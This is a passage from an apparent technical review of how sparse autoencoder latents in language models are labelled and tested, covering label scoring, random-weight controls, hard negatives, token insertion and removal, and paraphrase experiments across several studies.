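The scorers were not necessarily counting markers. When Chen rebuilt the tests so that both kinds of example had the same distribution of markers, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but the score from a Llama model that Neuronpedia had used changed by only −0.001. Chen found no evidence that the flaw changed which latents ranked highest, though the test for this might have missed an effect.

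Chen found a related problem with simulation, using OpenAI's data for 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. A predictor given each passage's true average activation, but no information about individual tokens, had a mean correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator using the published explanations. No real label could supply the exact averages, so 0.288 is a ceiling for this kind of prediction. Still, the result shows that telling the top passages apart from the random ones is enough to score higher than most explanations did. A label that names the subject of the top passages can raise its score this way without identifying the word that matters.

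Chen therefore proposes two conditions for counting a score as evidence about a label. The score must beat every rule that ignores the label, and it must drop to the level of those rules when the scorer is given another latent's label. These conditions are a sensible minimum, but an overstated label could meet them. If a latent tracks the word "wait", the label "reconsidering an earlier step" would still do far better than an unrelated label, because it correctly describes most texts that contain the word. Chen's check can show that the scorer used the label, but not whether the latent tracks the idea or only the word.

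### Models with random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether the scores can distinguish SAEs trained on a working language model from SAEs trained on a model that has learned nothing. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a copy with every weight replaced by random numbers, matched to the mean and variance of the originals
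- a similar copy that kept its trained token embeddings
- the model as it was before any training
- the control described earlier, with fresh random noise as the embedding of every token

For each version, they trained SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing. The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, as with balanced accuracy.

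In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomized models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In small models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones. This is closer to the earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

Random weights scramble an activation the same way each time, so a randomized model with fixed embeddings still gives each token a recognizable starting point. An SAE can learn a latent for "lantern" from this even though the model has learned nothing about lanterns. The control uses fresh noise at every occurrence of a token, which removes that consistency, and the scores collapse. Heap and colleagues also consider two more general explanations, that random networks preserve sparse structure already present in text and that they amplify it. They find some support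 for each in toy models but do not determine which matters more.

Token entropy distinguished the randomized models from the trained ones, because latents in the randomized models usually spread their activation over fewer tokens. Two SAEs can therefore have similar fuzzing scores even when one has much simpler latents.

The experiment undermines the inference that a high-scoring latent is abstract, because the score measures predictability, and a latent that tracks a word can be as predictable as one that tracks an idea. It doesn't show that the randomized models' labels were overstated, since "the word 'lantern'" could be an accurate label for a latent in a random model and would deserve a high score.

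Heap and colleagues tested one family of models and one text dataset, mostly with a single explainer. They observed more complex and abstract latents in trained models, especially in later layers, and they don't claim that SAEs on trained models capture nothing beyond what random models contain. They describe their entropy analysis as preliminary and not a direct measure of abstractness.

According to Chen, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that SAEs with random feature directions score close to trained ones. In its synthetic test with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction, like a good label score, is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the right features.

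### One label for many latents

A label can be accurate and still fail to identify its latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analyzed labels that researchers on the Sparse Feature Circuits project had written by hand for 722 latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. Only 235 of the labels were distinct, and 82.1% of the latents shared a label with at least one other latent. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times, across 18 layers. On average, someone who knew only the label would be about as uncertain which latent it described as if they were choosing at random among seven.

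The researchers' notes show what some of the short labels left out. Different latents labeled "plural nouns" fired in algebra, in scientific writing or in several languages, and others predicted words such as "are" and "were". Many could be token-in-context latents whose labels omit the context. Detection is unlikely to reveal this. Two latents with the same label that fire on the same test texts must get identical scores, and McCann expects similar scores when the latents fire on similar texts.

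However, a label that several latents share is not necessarily overstated. Ten latents in the collection have the label "she", which only names a word. Latents in different layers may also have much the same function, in which case the same label fits them all.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often machine-written labels coincide. McCann did not measure machine labels but argues that they should coincide at least as often, because explainers see fewer activations than the human labelers did and write short descriptions too. That is plausible for prompts that ask for a few words. Prompts that allow a full sentence should produce fewer exact repeats, though two differently worded sentences can still be equally vague. The hand-labeled collection is also unusually repetitive. Of its 15 most common labels, 13 concern whether nouns, subjects or verbs are singular or plural, so the 82.1%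 is not a good estimate for a random sample of latents.

### Testing labels on similar texts

A test is more demanding when it replaces random texts with hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts but do not activate the latent. Random negatives are still used, however. For example, *DECODE* (2026) uses them for detection and for an embedding score, which compares the label's sentence embedding with those of the texts. The embedding score could even favor an overstated label, because a sentence embedding mostly reflects what a text is about.

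Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for negatives that are similar to the activating sentences but on which the latent doesn't fire, then check whether the label wrongly predicts firing. For the "wait" latent, these could include "Hold on, I dropped the minus sign." The label "reconsidering an earlier step" fits that sentence, so a scorer would wrongly predict firing and the label would lose points. The label "the word 'wait'" would not lose points on this sentence, because the word doesn't appear in it.

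Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also changed how labels are written. Their format divides a label into components, which suits latents that respond to more than one thing, and their explainer repeatedly revises the label by searching a tree of possible versions. They report that both changes improved label quality and that the similar negatives exposed biases in existing methods. Components could help with overstated labels if one named the word and another the setting, since a tester could then check each separately.

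Neighboring latents can also be used to find hard negatives. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 with texts that activated latents with similar decoder vectors, but left the results in an appendix because the method did not properly account for latents that fire together. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar method and gives scores for both kinds of negative. The researchers sampled 100 latents for each of eight models, and one language model wrote labels from examples across the whole activation range. Another language model then tested each label on up to 50 activating texts and up to 50 negatives of each kind. The hard negatives were texts where the latent did not fire but another latent with a similar decoder vector did. The table gives the AUROC for standard SAEs.

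| Model | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.723 | 0.641 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.773 | 0.668 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.789 | 0.670 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.819 | 0.675 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.832 | 0.708 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.833 | 0.675 |

Scores for every model lost between 30% and 47% of their lead over chance when hard negatives replaced random ones. They also fell for every model when the two language models swapped roles. Labels for Gemma-2-9B looked clearly better than labels for GPT-2 with random negatives (0.833 and 0.753), but the two were practically equal with hard negatives (0.675 and 0.677).

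Some of the drop would occur even with perfect labels, because similar texts are harder for a scorer to tell apart. The rest of the drop suggests that many labels are broader than their latents, but it doesn't show how many of them name a concept when the latent tracks a token. The label "stop" would also lose points if the latent fired only on "don't stop", even though that label names a token.

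The errors researchers can find depend on how they choose the negatives. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a test with 20 activating texts, ten texts with no activation, and ten near misses, where the latent had some activation but stayed below the threshold for firing. Near misses can show whether a label is too broad by checking if it also fits texts that only weakly activate the latent. But if the "wait" latent has zero activation on "Hold on, I dropped the minus sign", that sentence cannot be a near miss, and the test would include it only if it happened to be among the ten texts with no activation.

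Hard negatives also address only half of the problem. They are texts that do not activate the latent, so they cannot include "Wait for the kettle to boil", which activates it but does not fit the label. To find such cases, researchers should draw activating texts from varied sources and from the whole activation range, or search specifically for ones that do not fit the label. As a different check, researchers can have a language model write new texts and test whether they activate the latent, as in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025).

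### Discrimination scoring

McCann proposes a score that tests whether a label fits its own latent better than similar ones. For a latent $f$, the procedure is as follows:

1. Record which texts in a large corpus activate each latent.
2. Choose the $k$ latents whose activating texts overlap most with those of $f$.
3. For each such neighbor $g$, sample pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$.
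4. Give a language model the label of $f$ and have it estimate the probability, $J$, that each text activates the latent.
5. Count how often $t^+$ gets the higher probability, and average over the neighbors.

$$S(f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{g} \Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

A label that fits $f$ and its neighbors equally well should score about 0.5. McCann estimates that running the procedure with eight neighbors and four pairs for each would take about 32 times as much compute as one detection score. McCann has not tested it on any latents, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

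In principle, it could be very effective against overstated labels. Suppose the "wait" latent has a neighbor that responds to reconsidering in any wording. The two overlap because writers often say "wait" when they correct themselves. A text that activates only the "wait" latent must then contain the word without the idea, like the kettle sentence, and a text that activates only the neighbor must contain the idea without the word. Random sampling tends to miss both kinds of text. The label "reconsidering an earlier step" would point to the wrong text in nearly every pair and score close to 0, while "the word 'wait'" would score close to 1.

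The outcome depends on which neighbors the SAE contains. If the closest neighbor fires on "wait" only in recipes, every text that activates it also activates the original latent, so there is no $t^-$ and no pair to test. Wide SAEs often have many latents for the same word, so this could be common. A practical version would need to skip such neighbors and look further for latents that fire without the word.

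McCann also suggests a correction that needs no new tests, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of latents that share the label. But this would reduce the score of an accurate "plural nouns" label by a factor of 101. An explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to each label, and an overstated label that no other latent shared would keep its full score.

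## What happens when the suspected tokens are inserted or removed?

Texts that contain a word without the idea, or the idea without the word, are scarce in random samples, but researchers can create them by editing. They can insert a suspected token into unrelated text to see whether the latent fires, or remove it from an activating text to see whether the latent stops firing. Ma and colleagues inserted tokens to test latents that seemed to track reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents reacted at least weakly, depending on the model, layer and texts. Many of them clearly respond to particular words, but even a very small effect could count as a reaction.

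### Sufficiency and necessity

Insertion tests whether a token is sufficient to make the latent fire, and removal tests whether it is necessary. *Formalizing and falsifying causal pathways of rare events* (2026) defines both ideas for any cause $X$ and effect $Y$ that are either present (1) or absent (0). For a latent, $X = 1$ means that the text contains the token, and $Y = 1$ means that the latent fires:

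$$\mathrm{PS} = P\left(Y_{X=1} = 1 \mid X = 0,\, Y = 0\right), \qquad \mathrm{PN} = P\left(Y_{X=0} = 0 \mid X = 1,\, Y = 1\right)$$

$Y_{X=1}$ is whether the latent would activate if the text contained the token. Among texts that lack the token and don't activate the latent, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share that would activate it if the token were added. Among texts that contain the token and activate the latent, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share that would no longer activate it if the token were removed.

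A researcher can edit a text and rerun a language model on it, whereas most events can't be repeated with one thing changed. Suppose a "wait" latent doesn't fire on any of 200 recipe sentences, but fires on 188 of them after the researcher inserts "wait". The probability of sufficiency (PS) is then 94%. If the latent fires on 200 corrections that begin with "wait", but stops firing on 190 of them when "hold on" replaces the word, the probability of necessity (PN) is 95%.

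| Does inserting the token make the latent fire? | Does removing it make the latent stop? | What the results fit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A token latent |
| Yes | No | A latent that responds to the token and to something else, such as another word or the idea |
| No | Yes | A token-in-context latent |
| No | No | A concept latent, or a latent for some other token |

These readings hold only if the edit changes the token without changing the concept. Inserting "Golden Gate Bridge" into a recipe also inserts the concept, so a latent that fires could be tracking either one. Insertion is more informative for words like "wait" and "therefore", which can appear without any reasoning. Deleting "verdict" from a sentence about a verdict also removes part of the meaning, so it is usually better to replace the word with a synonym.

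A token can also matter without being necessary, because other cues may carry the same information. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) trained a simple word-frequency classifier to separate high-scoring from low-scoring solutions written by a language model. Its AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.83 when they removed digits and answer formatting. Yet a classifier that used only the solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed answer reached 0.70. The structure of a solution was therefore informative, but the remaining words made up for the missing formatting. A latent that responds to several cue words could likewise pass a removal test if the tester removes only one of them.

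### Pruning and replacing tokens

Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated this kind of editing for neurons. They applied it to all 18,432 neurons in the middle sublayers of a six-layer model, which had a design that encourages each neuron to respond to one thing. For each neuron, the method starts with its top-activating passages and works as follows:

1. Find the token on which the neuron fires most strongly. Starting from that token alone, add the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation is at least half of what it was in the full passage.
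2. Replace each remaining token with padding. If the activation falls sharply, the replaced token is important.
3. Use a small language model, DistilBERT, to suggest substitutes for the important context tokens. Keep the new versions that retain more than half of the activation.
4. Combine the results into a graph of token patterns, with wildcards where any token will do.

The graph can then predict where the neuron will fire in new text. Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten top-activating passages and tested it on ten others. They compared the graphs with two lookup tables, one storing the single tokens on which the neuron had fired and the other storing each token with the five before it.

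| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Single tokens | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Tokens with the five before | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

The single-token results roughly test whether a token is necessary and sufficient for a neuron to fire on natural text. In the first layer, the stored tokens accounted for 89% of the later firing, so the neurons seldom fired on a token outside the table. But fewer than half of the table's predictions were right, so the token was often not enough without the right context. In the last layer, only a fifth were right. These neurons behaved more like token-in-context units than pure token detectors, at least on their top-activating passages.

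One neuron in the fifth layer shows how a token pattern can look like a topic. The neuron depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on the token "idae", which ends scientific family names such as "Gekkonidae". As Foote and colleagues lengthened the context, the activation jumped each time the added text included another "idae". An explainer shown these passages could reasonably label the neuron "reptile classification". A passage that used the same animals' everyday names would test that label, but the method never produces such a passage.

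The method substitutes tokens only in the context and leaves the token on which the neuron fires unchanged. If a neuron fires on "verdict", the method may show that "jury" can replace "judge" a few words earlier, but it doesn't test "ruling" in place of "verdict". Unless another stored passage happens to contain "ruling", the method can't show that the neuron fires on that word too. Foote and colleagues suggest matching tokens by meaning instead of exact spelling, which would partly address this.

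Gao and colleagues used an adapted version of this method to describe SAE latents with token patterns, because they wanted explanations that were both necessary and sufficient for firing. They started from random activations instead of only the strongest, and added a padding token at the beginning of the text to check whether the latent depended on absolute position. For one latent, the patterns had a precision of only 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method captures only very simple patterns.

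*Beyond Token Scale* tests removal on SAE latents more directly, using backtracking passages rewritten without cue words. Latents from token-level SAEs missed nearly all of these passages, which suggests that the cues were close to necessary for those latents to activate. But the rewrites changed many words at once, so they cannot show which cue each latent depended on.

Cho and colleagues set token latents to zero and measured how strongly the model then predicted the corresponding token. The prediction weakened significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, which is evidence that the model uses the latents. The experiment did not test whether a latent needs its token in order to fire, which would require editing the text rather than the latents.

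### Choosing latents that seem to track reasoning

Ma and colleagues began with a common method for finding "reasoning features", looking for latents that are more active on reasoning than on other text. They used two datasets with written-out reasoning, s1K-1.1, which has 1,000 difficult mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which has 6,000 questions and answers on varied subjects. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The researchers took 1,000 texts from each source, limited each to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's highest activation in each text.

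They then ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, which expresses the difference between two averages in units of the typical spread within each group:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_R - 1)\,s_R^2 + (n_N - 1)\,s_N^2}{n_R + n_N - 2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the latent's average activations on reasoning and non-reasoning texts, $s_R$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_R$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of texts. If the averages are 9 and 5 and both standard deviations are 5, then $d = 0.8$. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

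The 100 highest-ranked latents in each setting became the candidates. The main experiment covered seven layers across three models, each with both datasets, for a total of 14 settings. The candidates' average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

### Injecting the tokens

For each candidate, Ma and colleagues ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by the latent's average activation on them. They did the same for two-token and three-token phrases, leaving out phrases that were too rare. They then took 500 non-reasoning texts and edited them in eight ways:

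- adding three of the latent's top ten tokens at the beginning
- scattering three of those tokens through the text
- replacing randomly chosen words with three of them
- adding three of them as a comma-separated list
- inserting two of the top two-token phrases
- inserting one of the top three-token phrases
- inserting top tokens along with the context that often precedes them, in two versions

For each type of edit, they calculated Cohen's $d$ again, this time comparing the edited texts with the originals. They classified each latent by its largest $d$ across the eight types of edit. The table gives the totals for all 14 settings.

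| Class | Largest $d$ | Classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2 | 364 (26%) |

The range of 45% to 90% combines the first three classes. Counting only large effects gives a range of 23% to 66%.

| Model and layer | s1K: large effect | s1K: context-dependent | General Inquiry: large effect | General Inquiry: context-dependent |
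|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 17 | 54% | 21% | 47% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 22 | 23% | 55% | 33% | 44% |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, 27 | 38% | 25% | 29% | 36% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 17 | 58% | 10% | 46% | 21% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 22 | 63% | 10% | 47% | 22% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct, 27 | 66% | 11% | 39% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 46% | 23% | 25% | 41% |

The 1,400 classifications cover at most 1,289 different latents, because some latents were among the top 100 for both datasets. Results varied more across models than they did in the main settings. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, only 15 of 378 candidates (4%) showed a large effect, and in three of the four settings nearly half or more showed none. In Llama-3.1-8B, 37% had a large effect with s1K and 26% with General Inquiry. When Ma and colleagues ranked candidates by two other measures in one Gemma-3-4B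 setting, 95% and 96% reacted, compared with 90% for the original ranking. Over all 22 settings, the share of latents that reacted at least weakly ranged from 43% to 96%.

In eight of the 14 main settings, the average effect of injecting tokens was larger than the average difference between reasoning and non-reasoning texts, which had been used to select the candidate latents. In layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B with s1K, for example, the injection effect was 1.47 and the difference between texts was 0.89. The comparison somewhat favors injection, because it uses the best of eight edits and the edited text always contains some of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most of these latents respond only to reasoning.

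### How small an effect can count

Cohen's $d$ measures a shift in average activation, not how reliably a latent fires. Suppose a latent is silent on all the original texts, and fires at the same strength on a share $p$ of the edited ones. With equal numbers of texts, its effect size is

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2p}{1 - p}}$$

The latent would count as weakly token-driven if it fired on 2% of the edited texts, partially token-driven at about 11% and token-driven at about 24%. A latent could be in the strongest class even though the tokens did not activate it in about three-quarters of the edited texts. The invented "wait" latent, which fires on 94% of ordinary passages with the word and 1% of those without it, would have a $d$ of about 5.

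The average effects in the main settings were far smaller, between 0.52 and 1.47, which suggests that the typical candidate is not a clean detector of the injected tokens. The real latents may still have fired on many of the edited texts, since many were already active on the originals and their activation strength varied. An average can also hide a few latents with very large effects. Reporting how often each latent fired before and after the edit would make this much easier to judge.

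The researchers also required each effect to be statistically significant, but this makes no difference with 500 texts in each group. An effect of 0.2 already has a $p$-value of about 0.002, well below the 0.05 required for the weakest class.

Using the strongest of eight edits also raises the count, though chance explains little of the increase. If none of the edits had a real effect, the probability of at least one reaching 0.2 would be below 1%. More importantly, a latent counts as token-driven even if it reacts strongly to one edit and not at all to the other seven. Such a latent might need its tokens in a particular arrangement or position. Reporting each edit's results separately would distinguish it from a latent that reacts to the same tokens wherever they appear.

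Ma and colleagues also report activation levels for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B with s1K, the setting with the most context-dependent latents. These figures show how much the choice of average matters:

| Texts | Mean activation | Median activation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, original | 416.5 | 26.2 |
| Non-reasoning, after the best edit | 549.8 | 68.5 |
| Reasoning | 558.3 | 144.2 |

Injecting the tokens closed 94% of the gap in mean activation between non-reasoning and reasoning text, which Ma and colleagues describe as reaching parity, but only 36% of the gap in median activation. A few latents with very high activations dominate the mean, so the median better represents the typical candidate in this setting. The tokens clearly contributed to the typical candidate's activation but did not bring it close to its level on reasoning text.

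### Whether the token itself causes the activation

In the same setting, adding tokens at the beginning was the most effective edit for 69.7% of the latents. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the tokens' presence is usually enough to activate the latent. That is plausible, but tokens at the beginning can also change how the model processes everything after them. An opening such as "First, let's" might make the model treat the next sentence as the start of an explanation, and the latent could then fire on that sentence. The experiment records only the highest activation in the text, so it can't distinguish this from the latent firing on "First". Checking which token has the highest activation would show the difference.

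Token position could also make the reported rates too low or too high. Gao and colleagues found that in most layers of GPT-2 Small, activations at the first token are more than ten times as large as those at later tokens. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that some latents fire far more strongly on the marker that opens a text than on ordinary words. If that marker produced the highest activation both before and after the edit, the injected tokens would appear to have no effect even if the latent responded to them. If a text had no such marker, an injected token could land in the first position and activate the latent partly because of its position.

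Some of the latent's reaction could come from the edit itself, since a text with three stray words at the beginning or in the middle is unusual whatever the words are. A control with random tokens would address much of this problem. Researchers would make the same eight edits with equally common tokens that don't rank highly for the latent, and count only the additional effect of the tokens that do. Ma and colleagues do not describe such a control. The edit itself probably doesn't explain the largest effects, but it could matter for the 255 classifications with small ones.

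Natural sentences such as "Wait for the kettle to boil" would usefully complement automatic edits, because odd wording could not explain the activation. They take more work to write, but a language model could write many of them.

### What the rates apply to

As with the token concentration results, the candidates were the 100 latents with the highest contrast in each SAE, not a random sample. They make up 0.6% of the 16,384 latents in each Gemma SAE and 0.15% of the 65,536 in the DeepSeek SAE. This selection also favors latents for phrases that are common in written-out reasoning, like "let's" and "I need to".

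Nagilla and colleagues found a similar problem when comparing two groups of reasoning attempts. Of the high-scoring solutions, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-scoring ones. They concluded that the groups differed largely in whether the solutions were complete, not in how good the reasoning was. A latent that separated these groups could easily be responding to the boxed answer.

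The short texts may have further favored word-level latents. Sixty-four tokens is usually fewer than 50 English words, which is enough for a phrase like "Wait, that's wrong" but too short for most multi-step arguments. A latent that activates only after several steps of a proof would have had little chance of being selected. Gao and colleagues, who also used 64 tokens, warn that this length may be too short to reveal a model's most interesting behavior.

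The rates also don't measure how often explainers overstate labels. Ma and colleagues call the candidates reasoning features because of how they selected them, not because an explainer had labeled them that way. Some may already have accurate labels in a public catalogue, such as "the word 'therefore'". Treating the selection as evidence that such a latent represents reasoning would be the same kind of mistake as an explainer giving it a conceptual label. Measuring how often explainers make that mistake would require comparing their labels with the injection results.

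A latent classed as "context-dependent" may still track tokens rather than a concept. It could be a token-in-context latent if the edits did not supply the context it needs. The ranking only included phrases of up to three tokens, so a latent that needs a longer phrase could also be in this class.

It is still unclear whether the token-driven latents need their tokens in order to fire. A latent that fires on every "therefore" could also fire on inferences that don't use the word. The label "reasoning" would then be incomplete, but the latent would be responding to more than a word. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out latents that respond both to a cue and to some aspect of reasoning. To find them, researchers would need to remove the cue and keep the inference. The study tested paraphrases of reasoning only on latents that had not reacted to inserted tokens, so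 the 614 token-driven classifications rest on insertion alone.

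## What happens when the meaning stays and the words change?

Whether a latent keeps firing depends heavily on how the tester picks the new words. Ma and colleagues looked for the worst case by having a language model search for paraphrases that would stop a latent from firing and for texts without reasoning that would activate it. None of the 248 latents passed this test. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the average case with ordinary paraphrases, and latents with conceptual labels still fired on 85% to 93% of the English ones. The two studies also tested different kinds of latents and read the activations at different places in the text.

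### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues ran their search on latents that had barely reacted to inserted tokens, taking up to 20 from each of their 14 main settings. They showed Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens, a few reasoning passages that strongly activated it, and its activation on each token. Gemini hypothesized what the latent detects. In each round, Gemini then wrote five texts that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of strongly activating passages that kept the reasoning but changed the vocabulary and syntax.

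The thresholds depended on the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of that maximum. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below one twentieth of it. For a latent with a maximum of 1,000, the cutoffs would be 500 and 50, so a paraphrase that reduced the activation to 200 would not count as a false negative. The search stopped after finding three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds.

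One latent in layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct fired strongly on a passage about multilingual software, in which the writer needs to "break down the overall problem into smaller subproblems". A natural label would be "breaking a problem into parts". But when Gemini paraphrased the idea as "I will split the big task into smaller bits", the activation fell below the lower cutoff. The latent still fired strongly on a description of a safety manual that "categorizes the potential risks to break down the emergency protocols". Gemini concluded that the latent responds to formal vocabulary such as "break down", "categorize" and "thoroughly".

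The paraphrase is evidence against both labels, "reasoning" and "dividing things into parts". The safety manual is evidence against only the first, because it contains no reasoning but does divide something into parts.

Gemini classified none of the 248 latents as genuine reasoning latents, with high confidence for 236 of them. The result was the same for another 117 latents from Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Inserted tokens had little effect on many of the Gemma-2 candidates, so a latent's resistance to token injection is poor evidence that it tracks reasoning.

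The counterexamples also suggest why insertion missed these latents. Many seem to fire only in a particular sentence frame. One fires on "to" when it expresses purpose or necessity, as in "I need to". Scattering a few tokens through a web page doesn't recreate that frame, but a cake recipe containing "I need to sift the dry ingredients into a large bowl" does. Such latents are closer to token-in-context latents than to concept latents.

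Some of the texts counted as free of reasoning are debatable. One latent fired on a speaker who is assembling a bookshelf and looks for the pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom. Many people would call that practical reasoning. "Reasoning" is probably still the wrong label, because the latent did not fire on an impersonal solution to a division problem. But it could be tracking a speaker who plans aloud, which people can do in many different words, so a latent can fail this test without being a token latent.

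The final verdicts also follow no fixed rule. Gemini proposed the hypotheses, wrote the texts and weighed the results, though Ma and colleagues print its counterexamples for one setting so that readers can judge them. A useful control would be a latent whose conceptual label already has good support, such as the code-error latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. If latents like that also failed, the zero would reflect how strict the test is as much as what the latents in the study track.

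### What a successful search shows

A successful search shows that counterexamples exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Suppose a latent misses 10% of ordinary paraphrases. Ten rounds allow up to 50 paraphrases. If Gemini wrote all 50 without trying to silence the latent, and the misses were independent, there would be an 89% chance of at least three misses, enough for the latent to fail this half of the test. With a 5% miss rate, the chance of failing would still be 46%.

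The number of rounds gives some idea of how easy the counterexamples were to find. Ma and colleagues report it for 153 latents, and 75% of these needed at most two rounds. For that 75%, at least three of every ten candidates of each kind must have worked. This success rate is high, but the writer had seen the tokens that most strongly activated each latent and could deliberately repeat or avoid them. Three latents ran for all ten rounds, so the search was not always easy.

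Many of the false positives are also unusually dense with cues. In one, a speaker "first comprehensively filtered the water supply", then "thoroughly inspected" the tanks and "accurately measured" the levels. This shows that the latent can activate on text without reasoning, but few people write like that. Someone searching a catalogue of latents usually cares more about how a latent behaves on typical text, but the worst case matters more in monitoring, where a model or a user may have a reason to avoid the wording that activates it.

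### Ordinary paraphrases in three languages

Karne used the English, Russian and Serbian versions of 300 sentences from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated news, educational and travel texts. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without losing information. The conversion changes the characters, and so most of the tokens, but not the language, wording or meaning.

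Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased the English sentences and translated the paraphrases. Two native speakers of each language then checked whether the paraphrases kept the meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96% of the English ones, 91% of the Russian and 71% of the Serbian as written, and corrected the rest. These checks make it less likely that a latent stopped firing because the paraphrase had changed the meaning.

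For each text, Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token in every layer of Gemma-3-27B. The Jaccard index compares two such sets, $A$ and $B$, by dividing the number of latents in both by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In layer 31, a text activated about 22 latents on average. If two texts each activate 22 latents and share 17, they activate 27 different latents in total, and the overlap is 17/27, or 0.63. The table gives the average overlap across all layers and the approximate number of shared latents this would mean for two sets of 22.

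| What differs between the texts | Mean Jaccard overlap | Shared latents out of 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Script (Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic) | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording (English original and paraphrase) | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language (Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic) | 0.50 | 15 |
| Everything except meaning (English original and Russian paraphrase) | 0.39 | 12 |
| Everything (English original and unrelated Russian sentence) | 0.13 | 5 |

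An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it have almost no tokens in common, yet they share about 12 latents, compared with five for unrelated sentences. Latents that track only particular words cannot explain that difference. The overlap score peaks at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, which corresponds to about 16 shared latents out of 22.

The 0.13 is a fair baseline for the 0.39 but not for the 0.63, because two unrelated English sentences share a language and a script and would probably have more than five latents in common. Karne instead compares the 0.63 with 1, the overlap of a text with itself. By that comparison, rewording an English sentence replaces about five of its 22 latents.

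The absolute values also depend on the model and the SAE. In Llama-3.1-8B, with a different family of SAEs, the overlap between the two Serbian scripts averaged 0.48 instead of 0.73, although the overall pattern was similar. On Gemma-3-27B, SAEs with 262,144 latents also gave lower overlaps than SAEs with 16,384.

The overlap also does not measure how much meaning two texts share. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that when the meaning of a text was changed in controlled ways, the resulting changes in its set of active latents did not match human judgments of how much the concept had changed.

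### How often latents miss the same content

Overlap describes whole sets of latents. To test individual labels, Karne calculated a miss rate. Let $P$ be a pool of pairs, each made up of a latent $i$ and a sentence $s$ on which it fires. For a new version $c$ of the sentences, such as the English paraphrases, the miss rate is the share of pairs in which the latent is inactive:

$$\text{miss rate}(c) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(i,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[i \notin F(s_c)\right]$$

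Here $F(s_c)$ is the set of latents active on the new version. A pair entered the pool only if the latent fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and another language model judged that the latent's label described content rather than spelling, script or a particular language. The labels came from Neuronpedia, with Claude Sonnet as the explainer.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
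|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
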